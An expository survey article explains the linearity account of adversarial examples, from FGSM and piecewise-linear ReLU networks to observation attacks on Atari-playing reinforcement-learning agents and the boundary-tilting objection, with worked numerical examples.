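# Linearity as an explanation of adversarial vulnerability, from linear classifiers to deep reinforcement learning

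## Small perturbations, piecewise-linear networks and learned policies

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model, chosen to make the model's output wrong or harmful. In the best-known cases, a change too slight for a person to see makes a neural network misidentify the object in a photograph, often with high confidence. Researchers still disagree about why this happens. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed the linearity account for classifiers. On this account, networks respond almost linearly to inputs with very many dimensions, so many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output. Others have since applied the account to networks that play games or control simulated robots, and part of the disagreement is about whether it holds for them.

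### The discovery and the first guess at its cause

Attacks on learned models predate modern neural networks. Serban, Poll and Visser recount in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) that Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and later Lowd and Meek, fooled linear spam filters by changing the e-mails. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues shifted the focus to how small the change could be, and found that a very small one could fool image classifiers.

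They chose a wrong label and searched for the image closest to the original, in straight-line distance, to which the network would give that label. The search worked reliably, and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a person could not tell the result from the original. Random noise caused far fewer errors, even when it was much larger.

Any explanation has to account for why an error lies close to nearly every image, yet a random step almost never lands on one. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the errors sit in "pockets", regions so improbable that ordinary test images hardly ever fall into them, but so densely scattered that there is one beside practically any image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers. There is a rational number between any two real numbers, but a number drawn at random from an interval has probability zero of being rational. One of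 the audience's remarks in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) is that a classifier could therefore be wrong on a dense set of inputs without any rise in its average test error.

The usual explanation for these pockets of adversarial examples was extreme nonlinearity. Researchers thought that a deep network was flexible enough for its output to change sharply between training examples, and that with too little regularization it would do so on inputs nobody tests.

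Two early results cast doubt on the guess that sharp nonlinearity causes adversarial vulnerability, though neither establishes the actual cause. Szegedy and colleagues had also attacked a linear classifier, and it failed too. Gu and Rigazio then examined the pockets of adversarial examples and, according to Serban and colleagues, found them fairly large and locally continuous, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are tiny, isolated errors.

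### Sizes of perturbation and kinds of attacker

The literature measures how small a perturbation is in several ways. Suppose we add the perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0) to an image of three pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The perturbation's max norm (ℓ∞) is the largest absolute change to any one pixel, 0.04. Its ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. Its ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.07.

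The choice of norm matters because it determines which changes an attacker can make within a given limit. In a three-pixel image, a max-norm limit of ε = 0.04 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.04. Changing all three by the full amount gives a perturbation with an ℓ1 norm of 0.12, but an attacker with an ℓ1 limit of 0.12 could instead change a single pixel by 0.12. In an image with thousands of pixels, the max-norm attack looks like a faint haze over the whole image, while the ℓ1 attack looks like a few conspicuous dots.

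The argument over linearity is mostly about the max norm, which Goodfellow and colleagues chose because digital images have limited precision. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier ought to ignore a perturbation that stays below that on every pixel. But a norm only approximates what a person would notice, and Serban and colleagues counted the choice of measure among the field's open questions.

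Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute its gradient, the list of rates at which an output changes as each input value changes. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model. They may be able to send it inputs and observe the outputs, or they may train a substitute model and attack that, hoping the same perturbation works on the target. A perturbation that works on both is said to transfer. Black-box attackers can know more or less about the target. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested two such attackers in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. One knew everything about how the target learned except its random starting weights, and the other did not know the training algorithm either.

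The problem has persisted since these early experiments. NIST, the US standards institute, says AI technologies "remain vulnerable to attacks", and in March 2025 it approved a new edition of its official taxonomy of these attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025).

### A linear score, and a network made of linear pieces

The simplest way to score an image is to multiply each pixel by a weight, add up the results and add a constant. The score is w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary, which is flat for this model.

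What makes the model linear is that a given change to the input has the same effect wherever it starts. With weights (2, −1, 0.5), the perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0) adds 2 × 0.03 + (−1) × (−0.04) = 0.10 to the score of every three-pixel image there is. The gradient is w everywhere. (Strictly, the constant b makes the function affine rather than linear, but most of the literature says "linear" and means affine.)

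A neural network stacks many such sums in layers, with a nonlinear step between them. A very common step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, w·x + b), so it outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU is therefore linear in one region of its input space and outputs zero in the other, and the border between the two regions is flat, as Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues point out in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014).

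As long as the same units stay on, the whole network computes a single affine function, however deep it is. Each unit that is on passes its weighted sum to the next layer unchanged, each unit that is off contributes nothing, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) write this function as f(x) = W_r x + b_r on region r. W_r is the product of the weight matrices of all the layers, after setting to zero the entries that belong to units that are off.

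Two units are enough to see it. Let the input be two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and let

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), f = 2h₁ − 3h₂.

The lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂ cross, and they cut the plane into four regions:

| Units on | Where | f on the region | Slope in (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 | (0, 0) |
| h₁ only | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 | (2, 2) |
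| h₂ only | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ > x₂ | −3x₁ + 3x₂ | (−3, 3) |
| both | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | −x₁ + 5x₂ − 2 | (−1, 5) |

Four is also the most linear regions that two units can produce. For a single layer with n units and d inputs, Montúfar and colleagues give the maximum as C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d), which here is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

Suppose the network outputs "yes" when f is positive. At (0.9, 0.6) both units are on and f = 0.1. The slope there is (−1, 5), so an attacker who can change each input by 0.04 raises x₁ and lowers x₂. That changes f by −0.04 − 0.20 = −0.24, so f falls to −0.14 and the output flips. Both units stay on throughout, so the slope at the starting point gives the change in f exactly.

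The prediction is wrong near a border. Both units are also on at (0.53, 0.51), and if the attacker lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by 0.04 each, the predicted rise, based on the slope, is 0.24. The actual rise is 0.06, because h₂ switches off partway through the change.

A piecewise-linear network is not necessarily close to linear. With enough small pieces it can follow a curve as closely as one likes, and the maximum number of pieces grows exponentially with the network's depth. The linearity account therefore also requires the pieces to be large, or neighbouring pieces to have similar slopes, over the distance that an attack covers. Only measurements on trained networks can show whether this is true. Counts of linear regions alone are unreliable evidence because they depend on how a region is defined. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear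 Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions in use, and one small network with six hidden units has from three to seven regions depending on the definition.

### Policies, and where an attack on them enters

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called an agent, to choose actions rather than labels. Early work usually tested agents on video games. At each step, the agent observes the screen and picks an action, the game moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, such as the change in score. The return is the total reward over an episode, such as one complete game. Training algorithms usually discount rewards, giving later ones less weight. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes, and it may specify one action or give each a probability. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected return if the agent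 takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to estimate Q-values directly from the pixels of Atari games. The network's input is the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. These pass through three layers of ReLU units and then a linear layer with one output for each available action. Each Q-value is therefore a piecewise-linear function of the pixels, in the same sense as in the two-unit example.

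Four training algorithms appear often in the literature. DQN (deep Q-network), from Mnih and colleagues, learns Q-values, and the trained agent takes the action with the highest one. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) directly adjusts a policy of action probabilities and limits how far each update can move it. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) trains such a policy, the actor, together with a critic that estimates how good the current state is. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced PPO (proximal policy optimization) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It keeps some of TRPO's benefits but uses a much simpler rule that discourages large changes to the action probabilities in any single update. All four algorithms date from 2017 or earlier, as do the first attacks on the agents they produced. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a later system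 had succeeded at 57 Atari games by 2020.

An observation attack changes what the policy sees without changing the game itself. The attacker adds a perturbation to a frame before the policy receives it, and the game carries out whatever action the policy then picks. Huang and colleagues did this to trained Atari policies, and *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) independently reported that very small perturbations were enough. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a DQN agent is about to make a good move in Pong, but a max-norm perturbation makes it miss the ball and lose the point. The perturbation is so small that it disappears when the frame is converted back to 8 bits. Under an ℓ1 limit, the best perturbation painted a fake ball below the real one.

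Mislabelling one photograph does not change which photograph a classifier receives next, but an agent's action changes the state and everything the agent observes afterwards. Mnih and colleagues note that an action may not affect the score until many thousands of steps later. The damage from a wrong action can keep growing after the attack has stopped, or there may be none. In Pong, a step the wrong way does little harm while the ball is at the far end of the court, because the agent has time to step back.

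Frames of Pong are not labeled with the correct action the way training photographs are labeled with the correct class, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the trained policy's first choice was correct and perturbed the input to steer the network away from it. They measured the harm by the drop in return, because a count of changed actions would not show how much each change mattered.

Training also differs, because a classifier learns from a fixed set of examples, while an agent's choices determine which frames it learns from. Before running their experiments, Huang and colleagues thought it possible that two agents that had learned the same game would be quite different, and that some training algorithms would produce policies that were harder to attack.

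There are then two questions. Does near-linear response make networks vulnerable, or do vulnerable networks merely happen to have it? And does the answer for image classifiers also hold for policies, which share the piecewise-linear form but whose actions affect the data they train on and whose mistakes affect the states they face later?

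## The case that linear behaviour is the cause

An attacker can find the best possible perturbation against a linear model with a line of algebra instead of a search. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation on that algebra and concluded that linearity is the primary cause of neural networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples.

### The worst perturbation of a linear score

Take the linear score w·x + b and add a perturbation η to the input. The new score is

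w·(x + η) + b = (w·x + b) + w·η.

The attack contributes w·η = w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ, with one term for each of the n inputs. Under a max-norm limit, each ηᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the attacker does to the other inputs, so the attacker can maximize each term separately. The term wᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, and it then equals ε|wᵢ|. Doing this everywhere gives

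η = ε sign(w), w·η = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn,

where m is the mean absolute weight. Moving every input the opposite way lowers the score by the same amount.

An image of 28 × 28 pixels has n = 784 inputs. If every weight is 0.05 or −0.05 and ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation shifts the score by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. A logistic model converts a score s into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that the image belongs to its class, so a starting score of 2 gives a probability of 88%. The attack lowers the score to −1.92 and the probability to 13%, although no pixel changes by more than a tenth of the brightness range.

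If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1, each pixel adds 0.005 or −0.005 to the score, and most of these contributions cancel. Their average is zero and their variances add up to 784 × 0.005² = 0.0196, so the typical shift is √0.0196 = 0.14. The score of 2 becomes something like 1.86 or 2.14. Flipping the answer would take a shift fourteen times the typical one, which in practice never happens.

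The worst-case shift is 28 times the typical random one, and 28 is the square root of 784, the number of inputs. The sum of n contributions with the same sign grows in proportion to n, while the sum of n contributions with random signs typically grows in proportion to √n, so the ratio is √n. This is exact when all the weights have the same size. Otherwise the ratio is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is somewhat smaller. For the 28,224 inputs of the Atari network, the ratio could be as high as 168.

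This explains why nearly every image has an error close to it and yet random noise seldom produces one, a puzzle that Szegedy and colleagues left open. In a linear model, every point on the far side of a flat boundary gets the wrong answer. The boundary is close in one particular direction, but in a space of many dimensions a random step is almost perpendicular to that direction and barely approaches the boundary. For random signs to produce a typical shift of 3.92 in the example, each pixel would have to move by 2.8, when the whole range from black to white is 1.

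Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking picture. A linear model responds only to the part of the image that lines up with its weights, so a faint pattern that lines up perfectly can affect the output more than a strong one that does not.

The damage grows more slowly with the number of inputs than the formula εmn seems to imply, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues showed in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). The usual way of setting a network's starting weights makes them smaller when a unit has more inputs, so that signals keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer. The typical weight then shrinks like 1/√n, and the worst-case shift grows like √n. If the image in the example had four times as many pixels, the weights would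 be 0.025 instead of 0.05, the worst-case shift would double to 7.84, and the random shift would stay at 0.14. The corrected claim is still open to dispute, because *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that the scores of ordinary images can grow with dimension too.

### From a linear score to a deep network

Designers try to keep deep networks close to linear because gradient-based training works best when signals pass through the layers without distortion. A ReLU is linear when its input is positive. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so it is piecewise linear. An LSTM (long short-term memory) unit, used for sequences, carries a stored value from step to step largely by addition. Designers usually tune even sigmoid units, whose S-shaped response flattens at both ends, carefully to keep them in the steep, nearly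 straight middle. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attack designed for linear models, one that needs little computation, should therefore work on these networks.

To build that attack they used the loss, written J, which is the number that training tries to reduce. It is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Near an input x, a first-order approximation of the loss is

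J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇ₓJ,

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attacker wants the last term to be as large as possible while keeping every ηᵢ between −ε and ε. This is the problem already solved for the linear score, with ∇ₓJ in place of w, so the solution is

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It is fast because backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, yields ∇ₓJ in a single backward pass, whereas Szegedy and colleagues ran a slow search for every image. Under the same approximation, the attack should raise the loss by ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁.

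The earlier attack on the two-unit network at (0.9, 0.6) was an FGSM step with ε = 0.04. If the loss were exactly linear throughout the permitted range, no other attack within that range could do better than FGSM. The more the loss bends, the more an attack that recomputes the gradient at each step can improve on FGSM.

### How well the attack worked

Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on test images from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

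| Model | Test images | ε | Error under attack | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Logistic regression is the clearest case because the model has a single list of weights, so FGSM gives the worst perturbation exactly. That perturbation is the sign of each weight, and a person looking at it would not easily guess that it had anything to do with telling a 3 from a 7. Without the attack, the model confused the two digits only 1.6% of the time. The shallow softmax classifier is almost as simple. It computes one linear score for each digit and converts the scores into probabilities, and it misclassified nearly every perturbed image.

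However, the perturbations in these tests were not tiny. On MNIST, an ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, or about 64 steps in an 8-bit image, while the argument from limited precision concerns changes of less than one step. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the larger value by arguing that MNIST pixels are in effect either ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the altered digits. That defence is reasonable, but it uses a different standard of smallness. On CIFAR-10, they rescaled the images so that pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, which made an ε of 0.1 about a fifth of a standard deviation.

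Goodfellow and colleagues used a photograph of a panda to show that an adversarial change can be invisible. GoogLeNet, a large network trained on ImageNet, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It classified the perturbation pattern alone as "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern does not itself resemble a gibbon to the classifier and has its effect only when added to a picture. Goodfellow added in a later article, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, that the change was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the image.

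*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that FGSM makes the model's top prediction wrong on about 63–69% of ImageNet images for ε between 2 and 32 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, so the attack works on large images. But the narrow range is odd, because one would expect a perturbation sixteen times larger to do much more damage to a model that kept responding linearly.

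These networks are long out of date, but the weakness persists. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested a CIFAR-10 network trained in the standard way. It classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but none when a set of strong attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

### Following the outputs along the attack direction

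FGSM takes one step of fixed length. To test other lengths, Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 back and forth along the attack direction and plotted a trained maxout network's ten scores, one for each digit, before they were converted into probabilities. The plotted scores had long straight stretches. The network classified the image correctly only in a narrow interval around the original, and beyond it the same wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε.

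Moving slightly further along the line did not bring the right answer back, as it should have if errors lay in tiny, scattered pockets, like the rational numbers. On the linear account, a perturbation only has to be large enough and point broadly the same way as the loss gradient, so each image has a broad region of perturbations that work. Goodfellow and colleagues also used this to explain why an image that fools one model often fools another.

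The straightness of the plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction and its scores along any line must consist of straight segments. The length of the segments is informative, but the plot shows it for only one image, one network and one direction. Goodfellow later published a similar trace for a picture of a car, scaling the perturbation from −10 to 10 times its size. He remarked on how linear the scores were far from the data, but an attack takes place close to the data.

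A linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the boundary, so a linear model should also be very confident about inputs unlike anything in its training set. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to classifiers trained on MNIST and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above one half. The maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors, and the shallow softmax classifier made it on 59.8%. Both results are consistent with the linearity account, but the deep network did considerably worse than the linear one, so linearity cannot be the only thing that determines the error rate.

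### Controls against other causes

Goodfellow and colleagues found that a generative model, which learns the distribution of the images themselves, can also be vulnerable to attack. They were testing the idea that ordinary classifiers are vulnerable because they learn only to tell the classes apart, and not what a real image looks like. They used a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine because it classifies digits well without a separate classifier on top, which could itself have caused the vulnerability, and because an attacker can compute its gradients. It got 0.88% of ordinary MNIST digits wrong and 97.5% of attacked ones, at ε = 0.25. They conceded that some other kind of generative training might still help.

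Another possibility is that the errors come from quirks of individual networks, which averaging many networks would remove. One experiment averaged the outputs of twelve maxout networks trained on MNIST with different random starting weights and different random choices during training. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% under an attack designed against the whole ensemble, slightly worse than the 89.4% of a single network. Under an attack designed against just one member, the ensemble's error rate was still 87.9%. This is expected if the networks are all nearly linear and have similar weights, because the average of similar linear functions is a similar linear function.

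They also checked whether the networks merely lacked practice with noisy images. They trained one maxout network on images in which every pixel had moved up or down by ε at random, and another on images with noise drawn evenly from the range between −ε and ε. FGSM still fooled them on 86.2% and 90.4% of images. The arithmetic of the linear score explains why such training is nearly useless. Random noise has an average effect of zero on the score, so the network almost never meets the one direction that would hurt it. (Training on FGSM examples themselves helped far more.)

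Goodfellow reported in his later article that averaging a model's answers over several glimpses of the same image also failed, as did weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training. He had found adversarial examples for every kind of model he had tried, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an input the label of the most similar stored example. Even these classifiers make a linear decision when choosing between two stored examples, because the difference between the input's squared distances to the two is a linear function of the input.

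The controls rule out some rival explanations, or at least simple versions of them, but they do not show that linearity is the cause. The generative model and the ensemble would have failed in the same way if all these models had learned to rely on the same fragile patterns in the data.

### What the argument proves and what it infers

The algebra proves that a model can be vulnerable without being deep or strongly curved. A linear score with enough inputs is sufficient under some conditions. The score must be small compared with the weights. In the worked example, the score is 2, and the attacker reaches the boundary by changing each pixel by 2/39.2, or about 0.05. If the score were 20, each pixel would have to change by 0.51, which would be visible. The perturbation must also leave the correct answer unchanged, since otherwise the model should change its output. *Mathematical theory of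 deep learning* (2024), a textbook, accordingly calls high dimension a "potential cause".

Theorists have since extended this proof from linear scores to networks with random weights. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved that in untrained ReLU networks of fixed depth, the gradient very probably hardly changes within a fairly large ball around any given input. A short step along the gradient, in the direction that moves the output towards zero, is then enough to reverse the output's sign. Relative to the input, the step need only be of order 1/√n. They attribute the vulnerability to how close these networks are to linear. The result does not extend to networks whose depth grows fast enough with the number of inputs, because their output becomes almost constant.

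This is the account's strongest theoretical support, because an untrained network's sensitivity cannot come from learning. But an untrained network also gives no reliably correct answers that a perturbation could make wrong, and Bartlett and colleagues left open whether training preserves the near-linearity.

The claim that linearity is the main cause in deep networks, and not just a sufficient one, rests on an inference. Linear models fail, deep networks resemble them by design, and an attack derived from linearity, FGSM, fools deep networks, so linearity is probably to blame. The inference is weak where it relies on the success of FGSM, which only needs the loss to keep rising far enough along one line. A network could bend sharply in most other directions and still fail. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) proved that a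 gradient step fools random networks of any large width and with many kinds of unit. Their proof requires the network to be approximately linear only along the gradient, not throughout the surrounding region. Even along that line, the assumption of linearity is contested, since *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions.

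For trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues provided better evidence than a single trace. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 by several methods and attacked them with perturbations of up to 0.5% of the pixel range. The share of images whose classification the attack could change depended almost entirely on the average size of the loss gradient, regardless of training method. They also enlarged the images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √n even after training, unless the training included strong enough protection against attacks. The first-order approximation therefore predicts most of the damage at this perturbation size. But 0.5% is only about a sixth of the 8/255 now standard for CIFAR-10, and a function with a large gradient can be nearly linear over a short distance but curve farther out.

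Opinion on the linear explanation has shifted with the evidence. In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* described it as "currently generally accepted". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) saw no consensus on the mechanism and proposed superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units to keep them apart. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists local linearity as one of several explanations.

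### The tension between easy training and resistance

If linearity is the cause, the property that makes networks vulnerable also makes them trainable. As Goodfellow and colleagues write, "Models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." Backpropagation works backwards from the loss, multiplying the signal by the slope of each unit. Where a unit's response is flat, the slope is close to zero, so little of the signal gets through and the weights behind that unit barely change. Near-linear units let the signal through to those weights and also to the input, where an attacker can read it.

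Shrinking the weights reduces the worst-case shift of a linear score, ε‖w‖₁, but it can also prevent a network from learning. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the first layer's weights in a maxout network. Even with a penalty coefficient of 0.0025, the network got stuck with an error above 5% on its training images. Weaker penalties allowed it to learn but did not improve its accuracy on the test set. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues described a similar conflict at the start of training. If the initial weights were small enough to keep the gradient from growing with image size, the signal in a deep network would fade before it reached the output, and the network could not learn.

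Smaller weights would not necessarily protect the classifier. Halving every weight in the worked example halves the shift an attack causes, but it also halves the score the attack has to overcome, so a change of 0.05 per pixel still reaches the boundary. Resistance requires a large score relative to the gradient, and shrinking all the weights equally does not change that ratio.

In 2014, the evidence for a tension between ease of training and resistance to attack came mostly from failed attempts. Models with enough curvature to resist attack, such as deep versions of RBF networks (whose units respond only near a stored point), had high error on their training data. Goodfellow and colleagues did not regard this as a permanent limit, and hoped that better optimization methods would eventually make more nonlinear models trainable. Unlike a shallow linear model, a network with a hidden layer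 and enough units can keep its output constant around each training image while giving different images different labels, but ordinary training does not require this.

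## The objection that a linear model need not be vulnerable

The algebra gives how far an attacker can shift a linear score, but whether that shift changes the classifier's answer depends on the size of the original score. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that once the original score is taken into account, neither linearity nor high dimension is enough to make a classifier vulnerable. They attributed vulnerability to decision boundaries that lie at a bad angle to the data.

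### The distance to the boundary

Under a max-norm limit of ε, an attacker can change a linear score by at most ε‖w‖₁. To bring the score w·x + b to zero, the attacker needs ε‖w‖₁ = |w·x + b|. The max-norm distance from x to the boundary is therefore

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁.

Any smaller attack fails, and the best attack of a slightly larger size succeeds. For straight-line distance, the same formula holds with ‖w‖₂ in place of ‖w‖₁.

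Suppose one class sits at (1, 0.01) and the other at (−1, −0.01), and b = 0. With weights (1, 0), the first class has a score of 1 and ‖w‖₁ = 1, so the distance to the boundary is 1. With weights (1, 9), the score is 1 + 0.09 = 1.09 and ‖w‖₁ = 10, so the distance is 0.109. Both classifiers classify the data correctly. But if an attacker lowers both coordinates by 0.11, the first class moves to (0.89, −0.10), where the second classifier's score is 0.89 − 0.90 = −0.01, so its answer is wrong.

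The two classifiers are equally linear and have the same two inputs, yet one is nine times easier to attack. The weight of 9 applies to an input that hardly varies in the data. That input adds only 0.09 to the score but accounts for nine tenths of the shift available to an attacker.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier that resists attack. Its 10,000 inputs were the pixels of 100 × 100 images. The left half of each image was random noise in both classes, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the flat boundary with the widest gap between two classes, on 5,000 images of each. It separated new images perfectly, with weights near 0 on the left half and near 1 on the right.

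With weights of exactly 0 and 1, a black right half has a score 2,500 below the boundary and ‖w‖₁ is 5,000, so the distance to the boundary is 0.5. An attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, and a person could not then tell which class the image belonged to either. Goodfellow and colleagues had written that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, and this classifier is a counterexample if that claim is read literally. Tanay and Griffin admitted that the problem was very artificial, but they objected that the linearity account does not predict which classes of images will be vulnerable.

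### Whether more pixels make it worse

If the number of pixels n increases while the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, w·x and the worst-case shift both grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays the same. Tanay and Griffin tested this on the 3s and 7s of MNIST by enlarging the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation and adding slight noise at both sizes. A linear SVM misclassified 2.7% of test digits at both sizes.

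The SVM misclassified 99% of the digits when the perturbation had an ℓ2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is 4.6/28 = 0.164 per pixel and 31/200 = 0.155 per pixel. The large images had more than fifty times as many pixels but were hardly any easier to attack.

Shrinking the weights as the image grows makes no difference. In the earlier example, enlarging the image doubled the worst-case shift while the score stayed at 2. But if the larger image merely repeats each pixel four times, the score also doubles (leaving aside the constant b), and the attacker still has to change each pixel by 0.05.

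Simon-Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless found that larger images make deep networks more vulnerable. Their proof concerns untrained ReLU networks. The slope of the output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the paths from that pixel to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights if all its units are on. The usual starting weights have mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, and about half the units are on. The average squared contribution of a path is then 1 divided by the product of the input counts along it. Adding up the paths cancels every count except the first, which is the number of pixels, n, so the average squared slope is 1/n. The typical slope is therefore 1/√n at any depth, and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient is about n × 1/√n = √n.

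With random weights, the score w·x stays roughly constant as the number of pixels n grows, because its terms have random signs and mostly cancel. The distance to the boundary therefore shrinks like 1/√n.

That argument holds only before training, but the √n rule also held for the networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. The networks all had the same number of parameters, and the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range. Vulnerability rose with image size, although accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same. The rule held about as well when the researchers shrank 256-pixel-wide photographs from a 12-class subset of ImageNet, so it did not depend on enlarging images by copying pixels.

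These findings are compatible with Tanay and Griffin's. The SVM's weights on MNIST formed a smooth pattern resembling the average 3 minus the average 7, so each added pixel increased the score as well as the shift. A deep network, by contrast, probably keeps some of the randomness of its initial weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that on the training images the gradient shrank during training and stopped depending on image size, even without adversarial training (training on attacked images). On test images the gradient grew during training and still scaled with √n. They suspected that away from the training images, networks tend to return to their large initial gradients.

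Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021), in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, credit Tanay and Griffin with disproving the linearity account's predictions that all linear classifiers are vulnerable and that vulnerability gets worse with dimension. The half-black images disprove the first prediction, but the enlarged digits show only that dimension need not matter. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) still mentions input dimension as a simple gauge of a model's risk, but dimension is a poor gauge unless one also knows how well the weights line up with the data.

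### Why a boundary tilts

Images occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. A boundary has to separate the classes there, but it also extends beyond, at an angle that the data barely constrain. Tanay and Griffin measured this angle from the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives an image the label of the class whose average image is closer. Its weights point straight from one average to the other. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, showed that for two classes of equal size with averages i and j, the mean straight-line distance from the images to the boundary is

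½‖j − i‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle of tilt. (Misclassified images count as negative distances.) In the two-input example, the weights (1, 9) tilt the boundary by 83 degrees, which reduces this distance from 1 to 0.12.

A large tilt can leave accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose the data follow a bell curve with variance 1 in one direction and a millionth in another. Tanay and Griffin calculated that tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of inputs. If the nearest-centroid boundary is at zero degrees, cos θ falls from 0.99 to 0.16 and the images are about six times closer to the boundary.

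High dimension matters in this explanation too. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, emphasize codimension, the dimension of the input space minus the dimension of the data. When codimension is large, many directions lead off the data, and a classifier can label the data correctly but mislabel points very close to them.

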